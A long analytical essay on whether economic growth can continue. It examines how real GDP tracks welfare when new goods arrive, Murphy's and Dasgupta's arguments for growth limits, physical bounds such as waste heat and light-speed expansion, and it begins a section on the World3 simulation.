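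Light also shows how a good can shrink as a share of the economy even as people use far more of it. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and each person used 6,500 times as much. GDP per person was only 15 times as high. This implies that spending on light per person roughly doubled at most, so its share of income fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The value people got from each unit of lighting fuel probably rose much faster than official figures suggest. But as light's share of income fell, each further improvement added less to GDP, however well statisticians measured it.

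Nordhaus had picked a favourable case, because candles and bulbs both supply light. For goods that supply something new, he suggested asking how much extra income would make people content to do without them. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell objects that there may be no such sum. Trammell imagines a medieval Mongol society whose only good is horses, and doubts that any number of horses could make its people as well off as a middle-class American is today. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) give the real example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic.

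### Food and string quartets

In August 2026, Trammell set out the conditions under which real GDP follows people's welfare. Everyone must have the same tastes and must divide their budget between goods in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Economists call preferences that meet the second condition *homothetic*. Under these conditions, each good's share of spending correctly measures how much a 1% increase in that good would benefit everyone. Real GDP then rises whenever people become better off, and the order in which goods improve doesn't affect the total.

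No actual population meets these conditions. Elon Musk, in Trammell's example, spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. When budget shares change with income, real GDP depends on the path the economy takes. If cheaper food leads people to spend more of their income on music, an improvement in music adds more to real GDP when it comes after food gets cheaper than when it comes before.

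Trammell describes an economy that at first produces only food, and whose output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once the number of performances is more than negligible, it grows by 1% a year. People get only a limited benefit from either good, however much of it they have. As food becomes plentiful, another meal is worth less and less, so people spend a larger share of their income on music. That share approaches 100%, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

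The speed of the slowdown depends on how quickly people tire of more of the same. In one version of Trammell's formula, with the curvature parameter set at 2 and both goods already plentiful, spending on food falls by about 4% a year relative to spending on quartets. If each good starts with half of spending, GDP initially grows 3% a year. Growth falls to 1.4% after about 57 years, when food makes up 10% of spending, and to 1.04% after about 118 years, when food makes up 1%.

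People are better off throughout, because they have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music. Yet real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet. If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall even further below that level, although people would have exactly as much food as if the quartet had never been invented.

Part of this is *Baumol's cost disease*, in which spending drifts towards services whose productivity hardly rises, and Trammell and Jones present it that way. But Trammell's point is also about invention. His paper *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) describes an economy in which output of an old good doubles every year while output of a newer one stays constant. The old good takes only 1/67 of spending, so real GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year. Without the newer good, growth would be 100% a year, but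 people would be worse off. This differs from the usual complaint that statisticians miss the benefits of new products, because the new good in the example is at first just expensive enough that nobody buys it, so there is no early benefit to miss.

Trammell and Jones propose measuring welfare by another route, from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. This sum, scaled up, is the *value of a statistical life*. It equals the benefit people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the benefit of an extra dollar. Interest rates help to show how the benefit of a dollar changes over time, which gives

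growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate,

where time preference is the rate at which people discount future well-being. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, their baseline figures are 6.0% + 1% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year. Their working paper puts the rise in lifetime welfare at more than fivefold since 1940, against roughly a doubling by conventional methods. The result is fragile, however. If the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, the same method implies that welfare has fallen by more than half.

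GDP growth could therefore fade without any shortage of resources. An economy of food and string quartets could have unlimited land and energy, and its growth could still slow to 1% a year, or to almost nothing if the number of performances could not rise. Such a slowdown would not be evidence of a physical limit. Real GDP can also grow while throughput stays flat. In Horii's example, medicines raise real GDP by 50% every period without any increase in the number of units.

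Horii proves more generally that measured growth can continue at a steady rate if new goods keep arriving, if each one becomes cheaper or better relative to newer goods as it ages, and if people spend little on very old goods. The number of new goods each year can be constant, and no good has to grow exponentially in quantity or quality. These requirements are much weaker than those of most growth models. But the result still requires that people never stop inventing things that buyers want enough to give up some of what they already buy, and no theorem can guarantee this.

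### Murphy's price argument

Murphy argues that scarce necessities would stop GDP growth even if new services and experiences kept appearing. Suppose that physical goods stop growing in supply when they make up half of the economy, while the economy as a whole keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century. Physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. People would then spend so little of their income on food, energy and materials that these would become "essentially free".

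Murphy finds this absurd for necessities in fixed supply. If they were that cheap, one person could buy them all and then raise the price. He concludes that their price must settle above zero, and that once it does, the rest of the economy can no longer grow.

Murphy illustrates the conclusion by assuming that non-physical activities can never exceed 75% of the economy. An economy that starts out half physical could then only double, which takes about 30 years at 2.3% a year. He admits that the 75% is arbitrary, but argues that any limit on the share would eventually have the same effect. The date when growth ends depends heavily on the limit, though. If non-physical activities could reach 99%, the economy could grow fiftyfold, which would take about 170 years.

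The argument first appeared in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a blog post in which Murphy reconstructs a dinner conversation with an unnamed economist. The economist first says that energy may become too cheap to worry about. Murphy presses him on how far its cost could fall from roughly 10% of GDP, and the economist settles on a floor of 1%. Murphy replies that the other 99% of the economy then can't grow in real terms, because energy prices would have to rise in proportion to any growth, producing only inflation.

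Noah Smith answered the dialogue on his blog, Noahpinion. He pointed out that air is finite and vital to all economic activity, yet free. Anyone who tried to buy up all the air would drive up its price until they had to stop, and would probably lose money reselling it, which is why attempts to corner a market nearly always fail. Smith's reply predates Murphy's 2022 article but still applies to it, because the article repeats the point about a single buyer.

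The example of air shows that a finite necessity need not be expensive. Price depends on what people would pay for a little more, and someone who already has all the air they can breathe would pay nothing. For the same reason, air is a poor model for a resource that people want more of than they can get. If the supply of energy were fixed and everyone had uses for more, energy would have a price, perhaps a high one. Smith's argument about the single buyer is stronger. A monopoly over food could make its owner very rich, but it would mainly transfer income from buyers to the owner. It would not explain why musicians and programmers could no longer improve what they make.

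### Testing the argument with share-weighted growth

The definition of share-weighted growth makes it possible to test Murphy's conclusion directly. The derivation below is not Murphy's or Smith's. It divides the economy into goods whose quantity is fixed, such as food, energy and materials, and all other goods, whose quantity grows by 2% a year. The fixed goods contribute nothing to growth, so

growth of real GDP = (1 − share of fixed goods) × 2%.

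Murphy's argument depends on that share falling from 50% to 5% to 0.5%, which assumes that relative prices stay the same. But people's spending depends on current prices, and if the supply of other goods grows while the supply of food and energy does not, food and energy can become relatively more expensive.

| Assumption about demand | Share of spending on fixed goods | Growth of real GDP |
|---|---|---|
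| Constant share (σ = 1) | 25% throughout | 1.5% throughout |
| Hard substitution (σ = 0.5) | 50%, then 90%, then 99% | 1%, then 0.2%, then 0.02% |
| Need satiated below the available supply | Falls towards 0 | Rises towards 2% |

If the share stays at 25%, real GDP grows by 1.5% a year forever. The price of the fixed goods rises by 2% a year relative to other goods, so they never become nearly free. After a century, a unit of food or energy costs about seven times as much relative to other goods, and real GDP is about 4.4 times as high.

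This is the same 25% as in Murphy's illustration, where the rest of the economy stops at 75% of the total. A limit on the share therefore slows growth by a quarter but does not end it. In the blog dialogue, where energy costs 1% of GDP, real growth would be 99% of the growth in everything else. The rising price of energy is a change in relative prices, not general inflation as Murphy treats it, and people still get more of the other goods each year. He reasons similarly in a comment under the dialogue, where he says that the fraction of income people spend on the arts must stop rising. That is surely true of any fraction, but the amount of art can keep growing after its share stops rising.

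If substitution is hard, Murphy's conclusion follows. With σ at 0.5 and spending split equally at the start, the fixed goods take over spending just as the scarce resource took over income in the growth models. If the other goods grow by 2% a year, the share of the fixed goods reaches 90% after about 111 years and 99% after about 232. Growth dies out, and real GDP never quite doubles. People would live among vast quantities of entertainment and advice that they hardly valued, and would spend nearly all their money on food and energy. (In Trammell's example from 2025, growth disappears in much the same way if there is an upper limit to the benefit people can get from the good that keeps doubling.)

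If people need less of the fixed goods than is available, scarcity does not raise their price. Suppose farms can grow as much food as everyone wants to eat. Food would still cost something, because growing and delivering it takes work, but people would not bid against each other for it. As incomes rose, food's share of spending would shrink towards zero, which Murphy thinks is impossible, and growth would approach 2%. Air is the extreme example, and calories plausibly belong here too, since appetites are limited. Energy is harder to place, because people may keep finding uses for it as long as it is cheap.

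Murphy's argument requires the fixed goods' share of spending to rise towards 100%. It isn't enough for these goods to be vital, to stay expensive or to keep some minimum share of spending. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between physical goods as a whole and everything else has to stay below 1, even as everything else multiplies many times over. Murphy assumes something like this when he calls demand for these goods mandatory, but people can need a minimum of food without wanting to spend every extra dollar on it.

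He also has to assume that the fixed goods do not improve. The business writer Tim Worstall gave a counterexample in a comment under Brian Czech's *Limits to Growth – of Stuff, Value, and GDP*, an article that criticised Worstall. He imagined a world that uses all its copper for paperweights until somebody works out how to make computer motherboards from it. The amount of copper stays the same, but buyers value the motherboards more than the paperweights, so output from the copper has grown. As in the growth models, such improvements raise the ceiling on output even when substitution is hard.

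Murphy might reply that concerts and software need energy too, since he says in the dialogue that nothing of economic value is completely free of it. If each unit of every service needed a minimum amount of energy and could never become more valuable than it is today, a fixed energy supply would stop growth whatever happened to prices. But this assumes a ceiling on value per unit of throughput, which the argument was supposed to prove.

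The dialogue includes an attempt to support the assumption. The economist suggests that people might live in virtual worlds, with a mansion for everyone and no need to travel. Murphy answers that each person would still need food and a powerful computer, and that energy needs could not fall to an arbitrarily low level as long as some people refused to live this way. Smith replies that this does not matter for growth. Even if a hundred people refused and their standard of living stayed the same forever, everyone else's could keep rising with new inventions inside the virtual world. A minimum energy need per person limits population but not the value of each person's experiences.

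### Having enough

People who have enough food can spend more on other things, which can help growth continue. If they had enough of everything, growth would stop.

Economic models usually rule this out by assuming that people always want more of something. Smith thinks this assumption must eventually fail because human motivation comes from physical processes. He expects people to find ways of changing their desires until they are happy with what they have, rather than to obtain everything they want. They would then have no reason to make the economy grow. This is speculation about the distant future, but it is a more coherent account of how growth could end than the one based on food prices, because it doesn't require people to keep spending more on one thing while losing interest in everything else.

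Czech makes a related argument against Worstall. He asks whether anyone has ever had an experience that kept gaining value forever, and says that people who spend more on health food have less to spend on coffee. He is right that any single good has limited value, but Worstall's argument depends on new goods. Their combined benefits can keep growing without limit unless new goods stop appearing or matter less and less.

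Saint-Paul's *Secular satiation* models a market economy in which consumers can have enough of any given good, but firms can introduce new ones. A planner acting for society would always introduce enough new goods to prevent permanent satiation, but a market might not, even though innovation would cost society little compared with its benefits. Depending on what people expect, the economy can settle into either a satiated state or one where wants keep growing. Growth could thus stop because firms failed to innovate, before people had run out of possible wants. *New Demand Economics* (2025) identifies education as another influence on demand, since what households want at a given income depends partly on what they have learned to enjoy.

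Satisfied people may also get more of what they want without paying for it. A commenter on Czech's article argued that people can easily find pleasures that need few materials outside the money economy, and that they mainly need money for physical things. An evening with friends, for example, adds nothing to GDP. If people chose such evenings over paid entertainment more often, GDP could stagnate while their lives improved.

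Many critics of growth accept that life could keep improving. Herman Daly, commenting on the same article, called an increase in throughput "growth" and an improvement in quality "development", and said that development should still be possible if governments limited throughput. Worstall took this as agreement with his own view, since GDP includes improvements in quality. After his dinner with the economist, Murphy similarly conceded that if knowledge and the quality of life kept improving with a fixed population, fixed energy use and fixed GDP, this would be a form of growth, though people usually call it development. In his 2022 article, he also accepts that innovation and "qualitative development" could continue after growth has ended.

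Smith regards this as conceding the whole argument. That goes a little too far, because some improvements happen outside markets, and the statistics miss others, as they missed better lighting. But when a product improves at the same price, that should count as real growth, so "development with fixed GDP" partly describes bad measurement. The economist at Murphy's dinner gave the example of a dessert decorated with swirls of syrup but made from the same ingredients as a plain one. Murphy replied, "It all goes in the same place." If diners willingly pay more for the decorated version, however, its extra value belongs in real GDP.

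Murphy's remaining doubt is about speed. He suggests asking whether people living 400 years apart, with the same energy and income, would agree that the later life was better. He thinks such improvement could perhaps continue for thousands of years, but doubts that it could make life ten times better every century. At that rate, life would have to become ten billion times better in a thousand years without using more energy. It is reasonable to doubt this, whatever one thinks about food prices.

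## Calculations of ultimate limits from physics and ecology

Murphy's arithmetic about energy is much harder to dispute than his argument about the price of food. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts. Murphy extends the past century's growth, which he rounds to 2.3% a year so that energy use grows tenfold each century. At that rate, energy use would reach about 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. It would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in just over 400 years, and the Sun's total output in about 1,300. Another 1,100 years would require the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way.

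Murphy calls this progression fantastical and uses it only to show that historical growth rates cannot continue. It does so well because the details hardly matter. Ten times as much sunlight reaching the Earth would allow just one more century of growth. Slower growth would make more difference. At 1% a year, energy use would take about 920 years to match the sunlight reaching the Earth.

### Waste heat

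Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The temperature therefore settles where

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴,

with both terms on the left in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface and T in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, which gives a temperature of 255 K. Murphy adds 33 degrees for the natural greenhouse effect, which brings the result to 288 K, or 15°C. The table applies his formula to energy use that starts at 18 terawatts and grows tenfold every century.

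| Years from now | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 15°C |
| 200 | 3.5 | 16°C |
| 300 | 35 | 24°C |
| 400 | 353 | 80°C |
| 417 | 522 | 100°C |

Warming from waste heat stays slight for two centuries, then becomes lethal within the next two. How soon this happens depends on the growth rate, which has fallen. In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that heat from human activity would rival sunlight in less than 200 years at the growth rate of the time. Balbi and Lingam (2024) quote him and update the calculation in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. They estimate waste heat today at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, so waste heat is not a present danger.

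Boiling is also a much higher threshold than necessary, and Balbi and Lingam use two lower ones. Warming of about 6 degrees might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and about 42 degrees would cause a "moist greenhouse", in which the planet gradually loses its water. They conclude that energy growth of 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, but they count from the start of industrial growth, around 1800. Starting from today's energy use, their formula gives 6 degrees of warming after about 630 years at 1% growth, or 315 years at 2%. It gives a moist greenhouse after about 840 years at 1%, or 420 years at 2%.

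The model is crude, because it treats the Earth as a single point with an unchanging atmosphere. Still, its estimate of 0.36 degrees of warming from waste heat is close to the 0.44 to 0.54 degrees found in a detailed climate simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100. Technology that cut the heat from each unit of energy by nine-tenths would delay the dates by only about 230 years at 1% growth and 116 years at 2%.

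Solar power is a partial exception, since most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. But a dark panel also absorbs light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add about 30% as much heat as fusion or fossil fuels for the same power. At Murphy's growth rate, that difference would delay the same warming by about 52 years. Covering the whole planet with such panels would warm it by about 27 degrees by the same formula, and there would be no more sunlight to collect.

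All of this sets an upper limit on throughput. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, try to derive a limit on GDP from this. They assume that growth would stop once the world was 7°C warmer than before industrialisation, counting warming from both greenhouse gases and waste heat, and calculate how large the economy could be at that point.

| Energy sources | Warming from greenhouse gases | Largest possible GDP (2017 = 1) | Years to reach it at 2% growth |
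|---|---|---|---|
| Existing kinds of renewables | 5°C | 1.3 | 13 |
| Existing kinds of renewables | 2°C | 14 | 134 |
| Also fusion or solar power from space | 5°C | 1,784 | 378 |
| Also fusion or solar power from space | 2°C | 7,003 | 447 |

(The cases with 2°C of warming also assume that people give more land to renewables, which then supply up to 1 million terawatt-hours a year instead of 200,000. The world produced 162,000 from all sources in 2017.)

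Hein and Rudelle convert energy to GDP using a curve fitted to data for 1960–2015, when each 1% rise in energy production went with a rise of about 1.48% in world GDP. In the most favourable case, energy use grows roughly 410-fold and GDP 7,003-fold, so value per unit of energy (v) rises about 17-fold. After that v stops rising, because on the fitted curve it rises only when energy use does. Their ceiling on GDP therefore depends on this assumption about v as well as on the limit to energy use. Energy use and GDP grew together over those 55 years, so we cannot infer from the data what would happen to v if energy use were flat. Hein and Rudelle acknowledge that their results would fail if GDP decoupled from energy, and they see no fundamental reason why it could not, though they find little evidence of it so far.

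### Expansion into space

Generating power in orbit would not avoid the heat limit if people used the power on Earth. Reflecting sunlight would help a little. Hein and Rudelle estimate that mirrors in space blocking 2% of sunlight could triple the largest possible GDP in their third case, but a tripling amounts to less than a century of growth. Further growth would require moving the economic activity itself off the planet.

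The speed of light then limits how fast resources can grow. Suppose settlers leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light, and resources are spread evenly through space. After t years they have reached everything within t light-years, a sphere with a volume of (4/3)πt³ cubic light-years. Resources therefore grow with the cube of time, and their yearly growth rate is 3/t. That is 3% after 100 years, 2% after 150, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. After 150 years, the expansion can no longer support 2% yearly growth in throughput, no matter how many stars are left to reach.

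Cubic growth is a generous assumption, because real settlers would travel more slowly and matter is clumped, with empty space between stars and between galaxies. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2024) estimates the most starlight a civilisation could collect within a given distance. Across scales from a single planet to the observable universe, its fitted line rises with distance to the power of 1.5. Reaching ten times as far would therefore give a civilisation about 32 times as much energy, compared with 1,000 times if stars were evenly spread.

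They also question whether energy use would grow at all as a civilisation spread. The *Kardashev scale*, which the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by whether they use the power available to a planet, a star or a galaxy. Many later writers assumed that energy use and territory grow together. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare that assumption with ten detailed scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now. In one, people range from Venus to Neptune but use only about a third more energy than today. Energy use is lower than today in two others, and only one of the ten passes the scale's threshold for a planet. These scenarios show that constant percentage growth in energy use is a poor default assumption for a long-lived civilisation, though they are not forecasts.

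The light-speed bound limits how fast throughput can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. If v stayed fixed, output could keep rising as long as there was more matter to reach, but its growth rate would fall towards zero. For output to grow at a constant rate, nearly all of the increase would have to come from v.

### The efficiency of a given task

A physical limit on efficiency seems at first to limit v. Murphy's main example is lighting. The light produced per watt has risen very roughly tenfold per century, from candles through gas lamps and filament bulbs to LEDs. This rise cannot continue indefinitely, because a lamp cannot give out more energy as light than it takes in as electricity, and the eye needs a certain amount of energy to see white light of a given brightness. LEDs are already close enough to that limit that lamps would reach it in about 48 years at the historical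 pace.

The limit applies to light per watt, not to what people do by the light, such as performing surgery or reading a better book. Every task defined in physical terms, such as heating a room or lifting a tonne of bricks, has a similar limit. These limits stop v from rising forever through efficiency alone, but they don't stop it from rising through new or better uses of the light, heat and motion. To conclude that GDP is also limited, Murphy needs his separate argument about the price of necessities.

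### World economies per atom

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, starts his calculation with economic value. He assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, which would make it about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Using the highest published estimate of the Milky Way's mass, and treating all of it as hydrogen (the lightest atom), he calculates that the galaxy contains about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

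Some readers replied that quality of life can improve without more materials. Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by describing what such an economy would have to contain. One possibility is a single experience that sells for $10⁸⁵, about 10⁷¹ times the world's current annual output. Someone who judged risks purely by expected value would consider a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of it worth as much as that annual output. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and each took that chance, they would probably all lose.

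Karnofsky then assumes, more generously, that the best second of your life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who spends a whole year in that state. An economy growing 2% a year would exceed even this total after about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds only about 116 years.) After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

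The comparison is flawed because dollars per atom is not a physical ratio. A galaxy's mass limits how many tonnes of goods it can contain, but not how much more buyers will pay for this year's goods than for last year's. Statisticians calculate real GDP from comparisons of that kind. In Horii's example of the new medicines, real GDP grows by 50% every period while the economy always makes two units. After about 400 periods, real GDP would have grown by Karnofsky's factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰ with no increase in the number of atoms. The factor is so large because it is the product of hundreds of modest comparisons, and no buyer ever compares the first medicine with the last.

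Karnofsky anticipates this by specifying that he means "really real growth", in which people get 2% more each year of whatever is valuable about output today. This definition avoids the quirks of GDP, but it turns the argument into a claim about how good experiences can be. It also makes the gamble less persuasive. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, as in Stiglitz's simple case, then 8,200 years of growth produces about 234 equal gains in well-being. That is a large improvement, but far less than 10⁷⁰ times as much happiness. Karnofsky also calls the assumption about attitudes to risk "iffy".

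He does not claim to have proved such growth impossible. His better argument is that we should not expect it. Growth of a few per cent a year is only a couple of centuries old, and he sees no positive reason for it to last another 80 centuries. He also thinks that people capable of creating such extraordinary experiences would probably understand what makes things valuable, and would quickly arrange matter in nearly the best way instead of improving it by a steady 2% a year. This argument is speculative, but it gives a reason to doubt steady growth without relying on calculations of economic value per atom.

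### Diminishing returns to better designs

Karnofsky adapted his calculation from Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post about Murphy's dinner with another economist, Hanson accepts Murphy's conclusion but rejects the arguments for it. Like Smith, he points out that people who refuse virtual worlds would not stop growth. He answers the argument about energy prices with the constant-share case (σ = 1).

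Hanson's own doubt arises because he expects diminishing returns to everything, including better designs. He imagines a civilisation that has spent a million years searching for enjoyable virtual worlds. Even the earliest versions offered whole galaxies to explore and vast numbers of subjects to command. If the designs still improved by 4% a year, they would become a billion times better every 529 years. A user would then be willing to give up the current design for a gamble that offered a one in two billion chance of the design from 529 years later, and otherwise a world half as good as the current one. Hanson thinks that people do not care nearly that much about subtle improvements.

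This argument targets v directly, since it concerns how much more people could get from a fixed amount of mass and energy. The gamble is convincing against exponential growth in *utility*, the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for someone, but real GDP is a different quantity. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, a billionfold rise in income is 30 doublings. A person would then risk halving their income for a billionfold gain only if the chance of winning were at least 1 in 31. That is an ordinary gamble, so Hanson's example leaves room for GDP growth that adds steadily to well-being without multiplying it.

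But his premise also threatens GDP growth. If the best designs come first and later ones are barely distinguishable from them, buyers will eventually stop paying more for the new ones, and v will level off even with no shortage of atoms. We cannot determine from physics whether returns to searching for new ideas diminish that strongly, because that depends on research and minds.

### The Dasgupta Review's equation

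Ecology supplies another argument for a ceiling. Partha Dasgupta makes it in the Dasgupta Review, his 2021 report on the economics of biodiversity, which describes the human economy as "embedded" in nature. In *Human Impact on the Biosphere* (2024), a chapter of the Review's book edition, Dasgupta says that an economy can last only if it satisfies

Ny/α = G(S).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | World population |
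| y | GDP per person, so that Ny is world GDP |
| α | The efficiency with which people turn nature's goods and services into GDP |
| S | The stock of the biosphere: its forests, soils, fisheries and other ecosystems |
| G(S) | The rate at which a biosphere of size S renews itself each year |

The left side is humanity's demand on nature, called its *ecological footprint*. The right side is what nature can supply year after year. S and G each combine many different things into one number by weighting them with *accounting prices*, which reflect how much each thing contributes to human well-being, whether or not anyone pays for it. Dasgupta calls this adding-up "heroic (read impossible!)" and uses the equation to organise the argument, not to set policy.

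If demand exceeds supply, the stock shrinks. Dasgupta cites an estimate that demand is now about 1.7 times what the biosphere can sustain. World output was about $120 trillion in 2019, so at present efficiency the biosphere could sustain about $71 trillion. To sustain $120 trillion from the same regeneration, α would have to rise by 70%. Efficiency therefore matters as much as output. The Review estimates that α has lately been rising by about 3.5% a year.

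In the terms used so far, Ny is output, Ny/α is throughput and α is value per unit of throughput. The Review's equation is Y = vR with throughput limited to G, the amount nature can renew. Output is bounded if both G and α are, and Dasgupta argues that they are.

The case for a bound on G is strong. The Earth has room for only so much forest or so many fish, and a stock that has filled its space stops growing. *Reflections on the Dasgupta Review on the Economics of Biodiversity* (Groom and Turk, 2021) sets out the Review's model, in which a stock below some minimum also dies out. Suppose the minimum is 20 and the maximum 100. With the growth parameter set at 1, regeneration is 7.5 a year when the stock is 50, and it peaks at 10.5 when the stock is about 71. If people take 9 a year from a stock of 50, the stock falls to 48.5 after a year and regeneration falls to about 7.1. The shortfall has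 then grown from 1.5 to 1.9, and it will keep growing until the stock collapses or people take less.

The case for a bound on α is weaker. Dasgupta recognises that a finite biosphere does not by itself limit output, since someone could imagine turning its services into ever more output, and says "we need a further argument". He offers an analogy with heat engines, machines such as steam turbines that turn heat into work. Just as no heat engine can be 100% efficient, he argues, people can never treat their waste so well that it makes no further demands on nature.

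A heat engine's efficiency has no units, because the heat that goes in and the work that comes out are both measured in joules, and conservation of energy prevents it from exceeding 1. The second law of thermodynamics sets a stricter limit of 1 − (cold temperature/hot temperature), so an engine that runs between 600 K and 300 K can turn at most half its heat into work. But α is a ratio of dollars to biological regeneration. Dollars and biomass are different units, so α has no corresponding limit at 1, and it becomes 100 times larger if one counts in cents. Thermodynamics can limit how much wood a forest grows from its sunlight, but not how much a violin made from that wood is worth.

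The analogy also conflates the reasonable claim that every dollar of output will always place some demand on nature with the claim that this demand will always stay above some fixed positive minimum. Dasgupta needs the second claim to bound α. If the demand per dollar fell from 1 unit to 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, it would never reach zero, but α would still pass any ceiling. The impossibility of a perfect engine does not show that such a minimum exists.

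The Review's formal model supplies it by assumption. The model divides the demand on nature into what people extract and what they discharge as waste, each with its own efficiency, and puts a fixed upper limit on the efficiency for waste. With the stock of nature held constant,

output = G/(1/extraction efficiency + 1/waste efficiency).

If G is 1 and waste efficiency can never exceed 10, output is 5 when extraction efficiency is 10, 9.1 when it is 100 and 9.9 when it is 1,000, but it never reaches 10. Without the assumed limit, doubling both efficiencies would double output from the same G, and this could be repeated. In Groom and Turk's simulations of the model, waste efficiency grows towards the fixed limit from different starting levels, and a higher starting level only postpones the decline of GDP. More saving brings the collapse sooner, because extra capital raises output and therefore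 the pressure on nature. This is the reverse of the usual result in growth models. These conclusions depend heavily on whether the limit is real.

### Services that cannot replace one another

The Review makes a better argument when it describes how ecosystems work. It separates *provisioning goods*, such as timber, fish and fuel, from *regulating and maintenance services*, such as pollination, the recycling of nutrients and a stable climate. In a later article, *The Economics of Biodiversity: Afterword* (2022), Dasgupta accepts that people have often replaced one provisioning good with another, as when fossil fuels took over from wood. He holds that the old question of whether capital can replace natural resources applies to these goods. The regulating services, however, are complements, so if people damage one badly enough, the rest deteriorate too. Clearing rainforest, for example, warms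 the climate, which damages the remaining forest.

In the chapter on human impact, Dasgupta compares nature's services to the parts of a car, which is useless without brakes however good its engine is. He thinks these services depend on one another somewhat less strictly than car parts do, but expects ecosystems to change abruptly once people push them past certain thresholds. He also cites an international assessment that found that 14 of 18 categories of these services had declined since the early 1970s. He replies to hopes for a "weightless economy" that the prospect would be no comfort if the biosphere became uninhabitable first.

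This reply is serious because it would hold even if v had no ceiling. An economy that doubles v every 50 years can still destroy its soils in 30 years. By the same argument, an average over all of nature may mislead, since a gain in timber yields does not make up for the loss of pollinators if crops need them.

Complementarity does not show that α is bounded, although Dasgupta presents it as doing so. It means that people must keep a whole set of services working, but leaves open how much value they can create while doing that. People could keep forests, soils and oceans healthy and still go on improving medicines and music. This is harder to see because Dasgupta's definition of α changes. In the Afterword, α measures how efficiently people use regulating services. An annex to the Review, *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?* (Dasgupta, 2024), defines it by provisioning goods, for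 which Dasgupta allows substitution.

Groom and Turk similarly say that some economists who accept planetary boundaries could argue for decoupled growth within them. They also doubt that the 1.7 figure will convince mainstream economists. Part of the estimated overshoot comes from converting carbon emissions into the area of new forest needed to absorb them, as if planting trees were the only way to decarbonise. In farming, by contrast, the number of hectares probably understates the damage. Critics can therefore dispute the size of the overshoot, but this does little to weaken Dasgupta's warning about thresholds, because uncertainty about where a threshold lies is a reason to keep away from it.

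Dasgupta also draws practical conclusions from present efficiency that do not depend on a permanent ceiling. The Afterword reports an estimate, from a model fitted to current figures, that the Earth could sustain about 3.2 billion people at an income of $20,000 each. This implies a sustainable world output of $64 trillion, little more than half the 2019 level. People could raise this limit through better technology or restored ecosystems, and how fast they do so matters a great deal. The Review itself mentions genetically modified crops, heat-tolerant corals and the rewetting of drained peatlands.

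### Centuries and millennia

Damage to ecosystems is the only one of these limits that could constrain growth within decades. It is also the least precise, because nobody can measure S or locate its thresholds well. Waste heat becomes dangerous in about three centuries if energy use grows by 2% a year, and in about six if it grows by 1%. This danger depends on energy use continuing to grow. If energy use rose to ten times today's level and stayed there, waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.1°C.

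Karnofsky's calculation assumes millennia of 2% growth, but faster growth would reach the limit sooner. He takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI or digital copies of people could cause an economic explosion. An economy that doubled every year would pass his count of the galaxy's atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20. The light-speed bound would constrain such an economy's resources almost immediately, because it allows them to grow 100% a year only for the first few years of an expansion.

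If an economy stays on Earth and keeps growing by 2% a year, the century-scale limits mean that its growth must eventually come entirely from increases in v. With flat energy use, 400 years of such growth would require each unit of energy to support about 2,750 times as much value as it does today. The planet's heat balance neither rules that out nor makes it likely.

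## Computer simulations of global limits

Calculating each limit separately leaves out how the limits affect one another and how an economy would behave as it approached them. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a computer to study both. The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, officials and business people, commissioned the work, and Dennis Meadows led it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His team developed its model, World3, from a smaller one that Jay Forrester, also at MIT, had described in *World Dynamics* (1971). Forrester had founded *system dynamics*, which represents an economy or an ecosystem as a set of stocks whose levels affect how fast they fill and drain.

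### Loops and delays

World3 simulates five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Growth in population and capital leads to further growth, since more people have more children and more factories make more equipment for building factories. Population grows as long as births exceed deaths, and capital grows as long as investment exceeds wear and tear.

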